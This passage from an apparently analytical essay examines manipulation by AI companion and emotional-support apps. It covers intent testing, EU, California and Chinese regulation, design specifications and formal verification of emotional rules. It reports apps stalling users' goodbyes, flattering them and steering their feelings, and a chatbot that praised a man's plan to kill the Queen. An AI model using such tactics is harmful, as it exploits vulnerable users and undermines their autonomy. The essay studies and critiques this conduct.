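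Stated reasons are sometimes accurate, however. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once he had, it moved on to bananas, as its explanation implied. A verifier can check other explanations in the same way. If Nadia's app states that it kept her talking so that she would be ready for the phone call, the verifier can rerun the conversation with the call already made. If the app still tries to keep her talking, preparing her for the call was at most part of the reason.

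### Does intent matter if effects can be measured?

Someone who mainly cares about Nadia may find intent irrelevant, because her evenings with the app do her the same good or harm whatever anyone intended. Measuring effects also lets the verifier avoid relying on intent, a concept on which researchers don't agree. And a rule that requires proof of intent gives companies a reason not to investigate their own systems. Carroll and colleagues report that US law on market manipulation requires intent while UK law does not, and that most US law on deceptive trading avoids the requirement because intent is so hard to prove.

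The individual effects of manipulation are often small and hard to measure. No trial will detect the harm in an app keeping a user for one extra minute, though a thousand such minutes may matter, and by the time a trial detects their combined effect, users have already lost that time. A test of intent can detect the pattern after a few hundred simulated conversations in which the user tries to leave. It also helps predict what an app will do in situations that no trial covered. Even where US law doesn't require intent, courts treat it as key evidence.

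Some people would object to manipulation even if it did no harm. When Nadia was furious, the app kept her from sending a message she would have regretted. She was better off, but she might still resent being tricked into staying. If autonomy is part of her interests, she lost something that a mood score would miss. A hedonist would reply that this loss is real only if she finds out about the trick and minds.

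It seems best to use evidence of effects to judge whether an app is good for its users, because intent doesn't change how the app affected them. Evidence of intent should be used to judge how far to trust that result once the company updates the app or its revenue starts to fall. An app that helped people in a trial but fails the goodbye test needs another trial sooner than one that passes.

### The European ban

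The European Union's AI Act covers both intent and effect. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

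The Act covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble confirms that the provider need not have intended the harm. However, manipulative techniques must still be "purposefully" manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed reading this word functionally, so that a system acts purposefully if it shows a systematic pattern of manipulation in order to cause an outcome. Under that reading, the counterfactual test could provide evidence of purpose even if no employee intended to manipulate anyone.

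The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover have been possible since August 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025, but they don't bind the courts.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics fit the Act's account of manipulative techniques. Even if they do, the ban also requires significant harm, and Nadia's nine minutes would hardly meet that requirement. A regulator would probably have to show what months of such evenings did to her, or to users like her, and the farewell study didn't collect that kind of evidence. The Act's preamble states that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. A support app that calls itself a wellness product, and so avoids the rules for medical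 treatment, would find it harder to claim that protection.

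## What has to be fixed at the design stage

A company can add a helpline number or a limit on session length years after launch, but some evidence will exist only if someone planned at the design stage to collect it. For example, to show what months of late-night teasers did to Nadia, a regulator would need to know how she was living before the first one. If the maker of her app never asked, the regulator can't find out now.

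### What nobody can recover afterwards

If the maker of an app doesn't state its purpose in advance, they can wait for the results and choose a purpose that fits them. Suppose an app has no effect, and its maker measures ten things, such as mood, sleep and loneliness. If each has an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If that one is sleep, the maker can then claim that the app was designed to improve sleep. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their main outcome before a trial begins, and the maker of an app can do the same by publishing a dated statement of purpose.

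The baseline is Nadia's life before she started using the app, including how often she saw her friends and how she handled quarrels. If she tried to reconstruct it a year later, she would be relying on memories and feelings that the app may have influenced. Nobody seems to have a baseline record for the users who grew attached to GPT-4o.

A record of reasons covers why the app sent a message and why the company built it to send such messages. The counterfactual tests of intent need the version of the model that talked to Nadia, with the instructions it had at the time. If the company has replaced that version and kept no copy, a verifier can only test a different one. The model's own explanations are no substitute, because training shapes them too. A company can also lose track of the reasons for a model's behavior by changing too much at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

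Designers can't foresee everything, so a maker may need to revise an app's purpose. The app can still be checked against its purpose as long as the maker dates each revision, gives a reason for it and doesn't judge old results by the new purpose.

### Purpose, means and objective

A stated emotional purpose specifies the feeling the app should change, the situations in which it should do so, and the good that should result. "Supporting emotional wellness" can't be verified, because no result would count against it. "Calming people after a quarrel so that they can decide what to do about it" is better because the app could be shown to fail at it, for example if users calm down and then decide nothing.

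Vague purposes are common in this field. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an international survey of ethics guidelines, found that guidelines often mention doing good but rarely define it. London and Heidari cite a finding that roughly half don't mention benefit. This surprised them, because a system's costs and risks can't be justified unless it provides some benefit. One guideline in the survey proposed using customer demand to prove benefit. By that standard, Nadia's attachment to a companion app would count as proof that the app benefits her. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) similarly criticizes designers of emotion-recognition systems for giving too little weight to benefit and harm.

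An app can pursue a good purpose by bad means. It could get Nadia to call her friend by frightening her about a lonely old age, for example. Designers therefore need a list of permitted and forbidden means, and it should cover patterns of behaviour as well as phrases. A phrase filter wouldn't catch a comforting message that the app sends to everyone who tries to leave, but counting how often the app answers goodbyes this way would reveal the pattern.

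Developers have to keep the objective separate from engagement and revenue when they choose releases and set bonuses, as well as when they design the reward. Removing session length from the reward isn't enough if a manager then picks the release that kept test users longest, or if a team's bonus depends on the number of daily users. Ratings come only from people who still use the app, so a version that drives away its critics will appear to have improved.

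Complete separation isn't possible for a company that needs revenue. A flat fee removes the reward for extra minutes, but the company still needs Nadia to renew. It should also keep recording engagement so that it can notice a user who has started talking to the app for six hours a night. A workable rule is that the company may treat engagement as a warning sign but never as a target. A verifier can check this by looking at pairs of versions that served the stated purpose about equally well. If the company nearly always released the one with longer sessions, it was probably still choosing for engagement, regardless of its written policy.

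### Consent, questions and stopping

Users of most apps consent to data collection. Nadia would also need to consent to being influenced, which means knowing that the app will try to change how she feels, how it will do so, and why. The time to ask her is before she first uses the app, when she is calm.

The app has to be designed from the beginning so that users can withdraw their consent. The company can easily delete a stored profile, but if it has trained a model on a user's conversations, removing what the model learned from them may mean training it again. It is simpler to keep conversations out of training unless the user separately agrees. Users should be able to leave in one step, without the app sending a message that tries to change their minds.

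Even so, a user may keep consenting because she is attached to the app. At each renewal, the app could show Nadia what she wrote when she first signed up, so she can compare it with what she wants now. Her first answers shouldn't bind her, or the app would run into reward lock-in.

A rule for abstaining and asking determines when the app should stop guessing. Let *p* be the probability that the app has misread the situation, *c* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *q* the cost of bothering the user with a question. If her answer would settle the matter, the app should ask whenever

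*p* × *c* > *q*.

If a wrong reading is ten times as bad as a question, the app should ask whenever *p* is above 10%. If Nadia may be in danger from the friend and a wrong reading is a thousand times as bad, the app should ask whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The rule works only if the app's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about a tenth of the readings it gives a 10% chance of being wrong are wrong. Somebody also has to decide how bad each outcome is, and a company that wants conversations to flow will be tempted to exaggerate how bad a question is (*q*).

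Limits for vulnerable users need their own entry because averages conceal harm to a few people, as Williams and colleagues found with their simulated users. A maker should therefore report results for vulnerable users separately, which requires a way to recognise them. A program that detects loneliness is as useful to a sales team as to a safety team, so the design should restrict who may use its output and for what.

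The company should set conditions for stopping a conversation, one person's use of the app, and the product as a whole. It should choose the thresholds before it sees any results, because afterwards there will always be an argument for waiting another quarter. It should also plan before launch how it would retire the product, so that it can promise more notice than GPT-4o's users got.

### A specification for Nadia's app

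All of this can fit on one page. The numbers in the example are invented, and a clinician might well choose others.

| Item | What the maker commits to |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help an adult who is upset about a quarrel to calm down enough to decide what to do about it, and then to do it. Lowering guilt, anger or sadness is not a purpose in itself. |
| Comparator | A two-page written guide to difficult conversations. |
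| Success | After eight weeks, more app users than guide readers have done what they decided to do and still think it was right. App users see their friends at least as often as guide readers do. |
| Baseline | Before the first conversation, the user writes down who matters to her, how often she sees them and what she wants from the app. |
| Permitted means | Sympathy, questions, breathing exercises, reasons, open disagreement, rehearsing a call, suggesting people to talk to. |
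| Forbidden means | Claiming to miss her, stating guesses about absent people as facts, flattering her, opening a new subject when she says goodbye. |
| Objective | Clinicians' grades for replies, and users' answers at eight weeks. Session length, return visits and renewals play no part in training, in choosing between versions or in staff bonuses. |
| Consent | The user consents before her first conversation and again every three months, with her first answers in view. She can leave in one step. Her conversations stay out of training unless she separately agrees. |
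| Asking | The app asks a question if its reading has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, or 0.1% if she may be in danger. It doesn't return to a reading that she has corrected. |
| Vulnerable users | At signs of suicidal thoughts or violence, the app stops coaching and offers to connect her with a person. Marketing staff can't see these signs. |
| Stopping | A conversation ends at the hour she has chosen. If she sees her friends half as often as at the start, the app tells her so and suggests a break. If app users do worse than guide readers on either measure of success, the maker admits no new users until it has found out why. |
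| Records | The maker keeps a copy of every version, with its instructions and objective, and a dated reason for each change, including changes to this page. |

A critic can now point to weaknesses in the specification. An app could raise its success rate by steering users towards decisions that are easy to carry out, such as never speaking to the friend again. The measure of contact with friends should detect this, but it would also count against the app when a user rightly stops seeing a friend who bullies her. The maker could have a sample of cases reviewed independently, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

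Some entries also conflict with each other. A verifier who wants to rerun Nadia's conversation needs her messages, which she may want the company to delete when she leaves. If the company keeps every version of the model, the verifier can still test the old version on invented conversations, but he can't check what it said to Nadia.

### Proposals for building benefit in

In 2021, the researcher Desmond Ong proposed that developers of affectively aware AI should be held to "provable beneficence", which rests on proving that the AI is effective. He assigned the operators who deploy these systems a separate duty, responsible stewardship of data and of the decisions made from it. "Proof" here means evidence, which is a less strict standard than a mathematical proof that a system follows a rule.

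Dividing the work between model makers and app makers suits the industry fairly well, since the maker of a support app may rent its language model from another company. But an effective program doesn't necessarily benefit its users. A program could be very good at detecting that a user is lonely, and an operator could use it to time its offers. The maker of the model can't prove how an app it has never seen will affect that user, and the maker of the app may not know how the model was trained. Someone would have to be responsible for evidence about the combined effect of the model and the app on users.

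Another approach is to ask users what they want. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) propose conversations in which a user and a support agent work out together what the agent should do. The proposal is for agents that help people change their behaviour, for example by exercising more. Records of a user's behaviour are a poor guide for such an agent because they show what she does now, which is what she wants to change.

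In their example, a user, John, tells the agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so they add swimming. An agent that had only watched John skip his sessions might have wrongly concluded that he had lost his motivation and sent him more encouragement. By asking, Nadia's app could likewise learn that she avoids calling her friend because she doesn't know how to begin, not because she no longer cares.

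Chen and colleagues also argue that a direct conversation lowers the risk of manipulation, because manipulators influence a person's decisions without engaging with her openly. This holds if the agent asks fair questions. But the conversation also influences the user, and if she has grown fond of the agent, she may adopt the goals it suggests. The proposal does not protect against this if what she says is treated as final. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave aside what would be morally right for her and work with what she says she wants or needs. To test the idea, they showed focus groups sample situations and dialogues and asked for their views. This can show whether people would accept such conversations, but not whether the conversations lead to better support.

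*Affective sovereignty* is the narrower principle that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, by the framework's author, traces it to the case of a job candidate who received a low enthusiasm score from interview software. She had been nervous, and in her culture restraint is a sign of respect, but she had no way to contest the score.

In addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the framework penalizes a system for contradicting what the user reports about her feelings and for coercive or deceptive influence. While the system runs, a series of gates checks whether it is too uncertain, whether an action would go against the user's stated preferences, and whether the action looks coercive. If any check fails, the system hands the decision to the user, who can confirm, correct or decline its reading. A machine-readable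 contract holds her preferences, such as how often the system may interrupt her and which emotions it may ask about.

Three metrics are meant to make this auditable, and a few invented numbers show how they work:

- The *Interpretive Override Score* measures how often the system contradicts the user's own report. If Nadia reports her feelings 50 times and the app contradicts her 10 times, the score is 10/50, or 20%.
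- The *After-correction Misalignment Rate* measures how often the system repeats a mistake after she has corrected it. If she makes 10 corrections and the app repeats 3 of the mistakes, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.
- *Affective Divergence* is the gap, over time, between the distribution of feelings that the system infers and the distribution that she reports.

None of them is enough alone. Suppose Nadia is angry on half her evenings and sad on the other half, and the app always mistakes her anger for sadness and her sadness for anger. The distribution of emotions the app detects is identical to the distribution of emotions she feels, so the divergence is zero, although the app is wrong every evening.

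The first metric also needs a firmer definition. In a later post, Kim, who developed it, describes it as the share of turns in which the system interprets an emotion before the user does. If the app tells Nadia that she sounds hurt and she agrees, the remark counts against the app under this definition but not under the earlier one. If a company could choose between the definitions after seeing its data, it would report the lower figure.

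So far the evidence comes from a simulation, in which the gates and policy rules cut the override score from 32.4% to 14.1% and the rate of repeated errors from 36.4% to 13.2%, while the system deferred about 70% of its decisions to the user. How much of an improvement this is depends on which decisions the score counts. If it covers all decisions, and the original system deferred none, then deferring a random 70% alone would have cut the score to about 10%. If it covers only the decisions the system made itself, the drop means the system became better at judging when to speak. The author defends the 70% as respect for the user, but someone who opens an app because she can't sort out her feelings might feel questioned rather than helped. A study with 48 people that could have begun to settle this was still only planned when the paper came out.

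In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) want systems to aim directly at wellbeing. They think emotions serve goals, so a system should identify the concern behind a feeling before it responds. Sadness about falling grades, for example, calls for different help from grief over a death. They would collect a large dataset of personal episodes, recording people's beliefs, goals, actions and outcomes, partly by questioning them during their daily lives and partly in virtual reality. Causal models built on these data would predict which interventions help a given person over the long term. The system would then train in simulated environments to balance immediate concerns against distant goals.

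Causal models are needed because correlations can mislead. Suppose Nadia uses the app only after quarrels. Her mood the next day averages 4 out of 10 after evenings with the app and 6 after evenings without it, so the app seems to make her feel worse. But when she didn't use it after a quarrel, her mood the next day averaged 3. By that comparison the app helps by one point, unless the quarrels themselves differed. For example, she may have been too upset to open the app after the worst ones.

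This is the most ambitious of the proposals and the furthest from being built. Yin and colleagues present it as a conceptual foundation. A simulator can teach a system to serve long-term wellbeing only if the simulator already represents what makes people's lives go better, which is the knowledge the system lacks. Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon also gives the system more time to change what its users care about. The store of episodes would hold extremely intimate data in a form designed for predicting how people respond to influence.

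If Nadia typed, "I'm fine, and I don't want to call her," the proposals would handle it differently. A system designed for affective sovereignty would have to accept that she is fine. A system that used alignment dialogues might ask how this fits with her earlier wish to keep her friends, and accept her answer. One that used a causal model might predict that she will be lonely by spring and try to change her mind. Ong's proposal doesn't determine the reply, but it would require the developer to have evidence that the reply works. Nadia's specification draws mostly on the dialogues and affective sovereignty, because a maker could implement those parts now. It addresses the causal question by comparing groups of users, where a mistake does less damage than in a system that acts on its own predictions every night.

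### What the standards ask

The engineering association IEEE has issued two documents on *emulated empathy*, its term for a system's imitation of aspects of human empathy. IEEE (2024) describes standard 7014-2024 as providing guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning such systems ethically. The standard is meant to maximise human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation. Makers of companion apps have tended to improvise the decommissioning stage, which the standard covers.

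The second document, 7014.1-2026, which IEEE (2026) approved on 12 February 2026, extends this to general-purpose AI marketed as a partner. Such products include companions, co-pilots, agents and assistants, so calling a chatbot an assistant doesn't exempt it. The document is a "recommended practice" whose stated purpose is to give ethical recommendations for a product's conception, design and lifecycle (IEEE).

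Neither document is a law. A developer who follows them can show that it considered the right questions early, when a baseline or a stopping rule is still easy to add. But following them doesn't show whether users flourished, which someone has to find out by asking the users.

### What California and China require

California has two laws on companion chatbots. The older one, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes Nadia's app. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, with referrals to crisis services.

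From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. The office will publish data from the reports, but a count of referrals is hard to interpret. It could rise because the app detects danger better, because more of its users are in danger, or because it now sends the helpline number to anyone who mentions a bad day.

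The newer law, SB 1119, protects only people under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The law's text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must summarise their evaluations of each covered harm, describe their methods, and document what they did to reduce the risks. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing so, which is sensible because public tests often failed to detect the harmful training in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

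The law also contains the kind of list of forbidden means that Nadia's specification needs. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following, among other things:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- asking for purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship
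- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context

By default, a child's chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to another, with some exceptions for children aged 16 or older, and may not send push notifications. Sessions end after one hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher's report that operators must alert parents slightly overstates this rule, since the operator can choose the crisis line instead. However, a further provision requires the operator to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the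 conversations.

Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, without setting a separate date for the deletion. Since most California laws take effect on 1 January, the old duties seem likely to end six months before the new ones begin.

Independent audits start later still, with existing chatbots needing a first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an earlier version of the bill called for yearly audits. The auditor's report must cover the operator's policies and any tests of whether its safeguards work. The public gets only a high-level summary, and any report the Attorney General obtains stays confidential.

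China's rules protect adults as well. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction while imitating a person's character, thinking and way of speaking, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* classes Article 10 as a design requirement. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must carry out a safety assessment and report on it before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Separate Chinese rules on ethics reviews require outside experts to examine certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

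董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services"), think these measures define the services imprecisely and use too simple a criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They propose taking users' mental condition into account. This would protect a grieving adult whom an age limit would miss, but it would also require the provider to find out who is grieving.

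### Whether compliance shows benefit

Suppose the maker of Nadia's app follows both IEEE documents, files its California reports and passes a Chinese safety assessment. Someone reading the files would learn that the company has a crisis protocol and has considered several ways the app could do harm, but not whether Nadia is better off with the app than she would have been with a two-page guide.

California's assessments test for harm, and psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. An app could pass even if it wasted an hour of every user's evening, or made people slightly more dependent each month without any single month looking severe. The European ban on manipulation has a similar threshold of significant harm.

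Some of the rules could even deprive users of a benefit. A chatbot without memory can't remind a teenager that her friend apologised first after their last quarrel, and a chatbot that never encourages emotional reliance may put off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Legislators can reasonably accept such losses to protect children, for whom the dangers are greater and consent means less. But obeying these rules shows only that a company took precautions, not that the precautions left children better off.

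Required procedures still provide some evidence. A company that has to document its evaluations before launch can't easily invent them afterwards, and an auditor with access to the files may find that the company ignored its own results. California's penalties give prosecutors a reason to look for this, because they rise from at most $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation to $15,000 for an intentional one. But the detailed findings go only to the company and sometimes to the state, so parents and outside researchers see the least evidence, even though they have the least reason to trust the company.

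SB 1119 comes closest to addressing benefit in its clause on medical treatment. A chatbot may try to diagnose or treat a child only if it is designed for that purpose and the US Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. The agency considers both whether devices are safe and whether they work, but it doesn't review companion apps that don't claim to treat anyone.

Requiring every emotional app to prove its benefit in trials would probably go too far. Nobody has to prove that a novel or a choir does people good, and the cost of trials would keep out small makers but not large companies. A narrower rule would require makers that advertise an emotional benefit to publish the purpose, the comparator and the stopping conditions before launch, and the results afterwards, including bad ones. People could then read this information before signing up, and a researcher could check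 a year later whether the app had delivered the advertised benefit.

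## Formal proofs about emotional change

Nadia's specification forbids her app to flatter her or to state guesses about her friend as facts. A verifier could test the app in a thousand conversations, but the app might still break a rule in the next one. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of a system never violates a stated rule. Railway engineers, for example, can prove that a signalling system never shows green to two trains heading for the same stretch of track, whatever order they arrive in.

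Proofs are attractive here because conversations branch quickly. An app that chooses among three kinds of reply can produce 729 sequences of six replies and about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty. Testers can try only a sample of these, but a proof covers them all if the model accurately describes both the app and Nadia.

*Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) proposes a language for writing models of this kind. *Emotional Reasoning* (Brannstrom, 2022) presented an earlier version as a way to track a person's emotions during an interaction. That version covered only rules that favour pleasant feelings, and the new one adds rules that favour useful feelings.

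### Emotions as combinations of values

The model of emotion comes from the psychologist Ira Roseman's *appraisal theory*, on which a person's emotion depends on how she judges her situation. Brännström and Nieves use four judgements:

- *Need consistency*, which they treat as how important the matter is to her.
- *Goal consistency*, or how attainable her goal seems.
- *Accountability*, or who or what is responsible: herself, someone else, circumstances, or undecided.
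- *Control potential*, or how much she feels she can do about it.

Importance, attainability and control can each be low, undecided or high, and responsibility has four options. This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 combinations, 16 of which have names. For example, anger combines high importance, low attainability, someone else's responsibility and high control. If circumstances are responsible instead, anger becomes frustration, and if control also drops to low, it becomes sadness.

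An *action language* is a notation for describing what actions do. In this one, an "influences" statement gives the effect of an action under certain conditions, such as "comforting her lowers her sense of control if she blames herself". An "inhibits" statement makes an action unavailable in some states. The new "forbids to cause" rule lists values that must not follow certain other values. It applies to a change whichever action produced it, so it also covers side effects. If losing hope of a goal always makes a person feel powerless, a rule against powerlessness will block any reply that takes away her hope.

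A computer then searches for sequences of actions that follow every rule. Brännström and Nieves translate their language into *answer set programming*. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026) introduce this in *Answer Set Programming* as a declarative way of solving problems, meaning that the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a program called a solver searches for it. For a sudoku, the programmer would state that no digit may appear twice in a row, column or box, and the solver would return every completed grid that fits. Each such solution is called an *answer set*.

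The method also allows default assumptions that hold until something overrides them. This suits feelings, because the programmer can state once that every value stays the same unless an action changes it. Brännström and Nieves prove that each answer set of the translated program corresponds to exactly one permitted sequence of feelings and actions. If the program has no answer sets, no permitted sequence exists.

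### A proof for Nadia's app

A small model is enough to show how this works. Nadia feels guilty about the quarrel, and her app has three possible replies. It can comfort her by telling her that these things happen, rehearse the phone call with her, or remind her that her friend apologised first last time. Four named feelings come into it, with values from the paper:

| Feeling | Importance | Attainability | Responsible | Control |
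|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | High | High | Herself | High |
| Frustration | High | Low | Circumstances | High |
| Relief | High | High | Circumstances | Undecided |
| Sadness | High | Low | Circumstances | Low |

The effects of the replies are invented. Comfort relieves her of blame but also weakens her sense that she can put things right. Rehearsing shows her how hard the call will be. This only frustrates her if she feels in control, but it makes her feel powerless if she is unsure of her control. The reminder makes the friendship seem possible again but leaves more of the outcome up to the friend. The next table shows the feeling that follows each reply.

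| Nadia's feeling | Comfort | Rehearse | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Relief | Frustration | Guilt |
| Frustration | Frustration | Frustration | Relief |
| Relief | Relief | Sadness | Relief |
| Sadness | Sadness | Sadness | Relief |

Suppose the maker adopts one rule: *high importance forbids to cause low control*. This means the app must not leave Nadia feeling powerless about something that matters to her.

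If the app rehearses the call and then reminds her of the earlier apology, she goes from guilt to frustration to relief. Neither step leads to low control, so the sequence passes. If the app comforts her and then rehearses the call, she goes from guilt to relief to sadness, and the second step breaks the rule.

Comforting and rehearsing are both harmless as first replies, so a tester who tried each reply once on a guilty Nadia would find nothing wrong. Of the nine possible pairs of replies, only this one fails. Failures become more common as conversations get longer, and 473 of the 729 possible sequences of six replies break the rule at some point.

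The maker can fix this with an "inhibits" statement that makes rehearsing unavailable when Nadia's control is undecided. The proof that the fix works has two steps:

1. Nadia starts in guilt, which is not a state of low control.
2. From guilt, frustration or relief, the app now has eight available moves, and each of them leads to guilt, frustration or relief.

She therefore never reaches sadness, however long the conversation lasts. Computer scientists call a property that stays true after every move an *invariant*. Checking eight moves proves the result for infinitely many conversations, which no amount of testing could do.

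But the repaired app can also comfort Nadia every night for a year without ever rehearsing the call, and once she feels relieved, it can never rehearse the call with her again. The proof rules out a bad outcome, but the maker would need a separate proof that a good one eventually happens. The language can express facts about the outside world, such as "Nadia has made the call", but the published examples deal only with feelings.

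### Pleasant feelings against useful ones

Brännström and Nieves write two sets of rules. The *hedonic* set is meant to increase pleasant emotions and reduce unpleasant ones. Its invariant is that importance must never exceed attainability, since on their reading of the theory people feel worst when something matters a lot and seems out of reach. The *utilitarian* set (unrelated to utilitarian ethics) allows unpleasant feelings that may be useful, such as anger before a negotiation. Its invariant requires that importance and control be high, that attainability be no higher than importance, and that responsibility rest with the person herself or with circumstances.

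Nadia's guilt satisfies both the hedonic and the utilitarian invariants, but they permit different responses to it. Comforting her leads to relief, which satisfies the hedonic invariant because importance and attainability are both high, but violates the utilitarian one because she no longer feels fully in control. Rehearsing the call leads to frustration, which violates the hedonic invariant because the friendship matters and now seems out of reach, but satisfies the utilitarian one because she still feels able to act. A maker could therefore choose the invariant that fits its app and prove that the app satisfies it, whether the app comforts Nadia or rehearses with her.

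The hedonic invariant is also a poor test of pleasantness, because it allows guilt, distress, disgust and shame. The last three pass because importance and attainability are both low in those states, even though, according to the paper's own summary of the theory, this combination can produce mild negative emotions. Joy and relief have identical values in the paper's chart of emotions.

The theorem about the hedonic rules also requires that the person already meet the invariant at the start. Someone who is angry, sad, frightened or frustrated does not meet it, so the theorem gives no guarantee for many of the people most likely to open a support app.

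### The experiments and the cost of larger models

To compare the two rule sets, Brännström and Nieves paired each of the 16 named emotions, as a starting point, with each of the 16 as a goal, which gives 256 pairs. For each pair, they ran the solver once under each rule set to look for a six-step plan, making 512 runs.

Under the hedonic rules, the solver could reach hope, joy, relief, liking, pride and guilt from every starting point, but could never reach anger, frustration or shame. Under the utilitarian rules, it could reach frustration from every starting point, but never hope, relief or fear. The researchers take the agreement with earlier psychological findings as support for their rules. This support is weak because they wrote the rules to express those theories and no people took part, so the runs mainly show what the rules imply.

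In one worrying example, the hedonic plan from anger to liking, the solver first lowers the person's sense of control, then lowers the importance of the matter, and only then makes the goal seem attainable. Applied to Nadia's anger at the landlord who kept her deposit, this plan would make her feel that she can do nothing, then that the money hardly matters, and finally that she likes him. As a result, she might well miss the deadline for filing her case.

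The order of the changes also differs between the rule sets. About 80% of the hedonic plans began by changing the person's sense of control, while about 60% of the utilitarian plans began by changing who seemed responsible. A clinician could use such figures to see how a rule set tends to influence people before any user is exposed to it.

Each run took between 0.009 and 0.046 seconds on a laptop. The researchers didn't measure how run time grows with model size, but the number of combinations grows fast. A fifth judgement with three values would triple the 108 combinations to 324, and ten judgements with three values each would give 59,049. If the model also included the friend's feelings, each of Nadia's 108 combinations could occur with any of the friend's 108, giving 11,664.

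The number of possible plans also grows with their length. Even with 108 combinations, there are about 1.6 trillion ways to fill six successive steps, and six steps is a short conversation. A solver can eliminate millions of these at once when they break the same rule, so its running time may grow much more slowly than the count. In the worst case, however, every known method for problems of this kind takes exponentially longer as they grow. Proofs by invariant avoid the problem of length because they check single moves, but they still have to cover every combination from which a move could start.

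### The gap between the model and the person

The proof about Nadia's app is valid, but every fact it uses about her is an assumption. If the app has misread her and she is already unsure of her control when the conversation starts, the sequence that began with rehearsing fails at its first step. If rehearsing leaves her calm, the rule against rehearsing after comfort does harm for no reason. The solver would return the same results in both cases because it has no access to Nadia.

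The assumed effects are especially fragile because they require people to respond the same way every time. Brännström and Nieves acknowledge that real changes of feeling are uncertain and that their language doesn't yet represent this. If each assumed effect occurs 95% of the time, independently of the others, a six-step plan goes as predicted only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). In the other cases, the proof no longer describes what is happening. They propose adding probabilities, so that a proof would show that something rarely happens rather than that it never does. That would be more accurate, but somebody would have to measure the probabilities.

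The theory itself may also leave out important facts. None of the 108 combinations includes whether Nadia's guilt fits what she did, how strong it is or how long it has lasted. High attainability means that making up *seems* possible to her, so an app could satisfy an attainability rule by giving her false hope.

The paper's main example, which shows how much this can hide, concerns a man who was sentenced to nine years in prison for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Before the attempt, he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. When he wrote that he believed the killing was his purpose, the chatbot called this "very wise", then told him that he was well trained and could do it. Brännström and Nieves assign an emotional effect to each message in an excerpt from the conversation, and in their model the man moves from anger through guilt, pride and hope to joy.

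All three of the chatbot's replies pass the hedonic test, so by that standard encouraging a would-be assassin is good emotional support. All three fail the utilitarian test, and the researchers suggest that comparing the two results could help to recognise unsafe influence. But comforting Nadia also passes the hedonic test and fails the utilitarian one, so the comparison can't distinguish a soothing remark about a quarrel from encouragement to kill.

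The utilitarian failures also have little to do with the danger. The replies fail because they leave the man's control undecided, and in two cases because they leave the matter less than highly important to him. The rules cover only how he feels about his goal, not what the goal is, so a reply would have passed if it had kept the assassination important to him, made him feel responsible for carrying it out and given him a strong sense of control.

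The guarantee also has a gap on the software side, because it holds only for an app that sends nothing but replies from a plan the solver has approved. A language model composes its own sentences, so someone or something has to label each one as comfort, a reminder or flattery. The researchers did this by hand for a few lines of dialogue. A company would probably use another language model, and if that model labelled flattery as comfort, a rule about flattery would not protect users from it.

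### Whether an explicit mistake is better than a hidden one

Defenders can reply that every system that acts on emotions relies on some model of its users. In a chatbot trained on ratings, that model is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. A list of rules may be wrong, but a clinician can see that it allows shame, add a rule against it, and rerun the solver to see what else the new rule changes.

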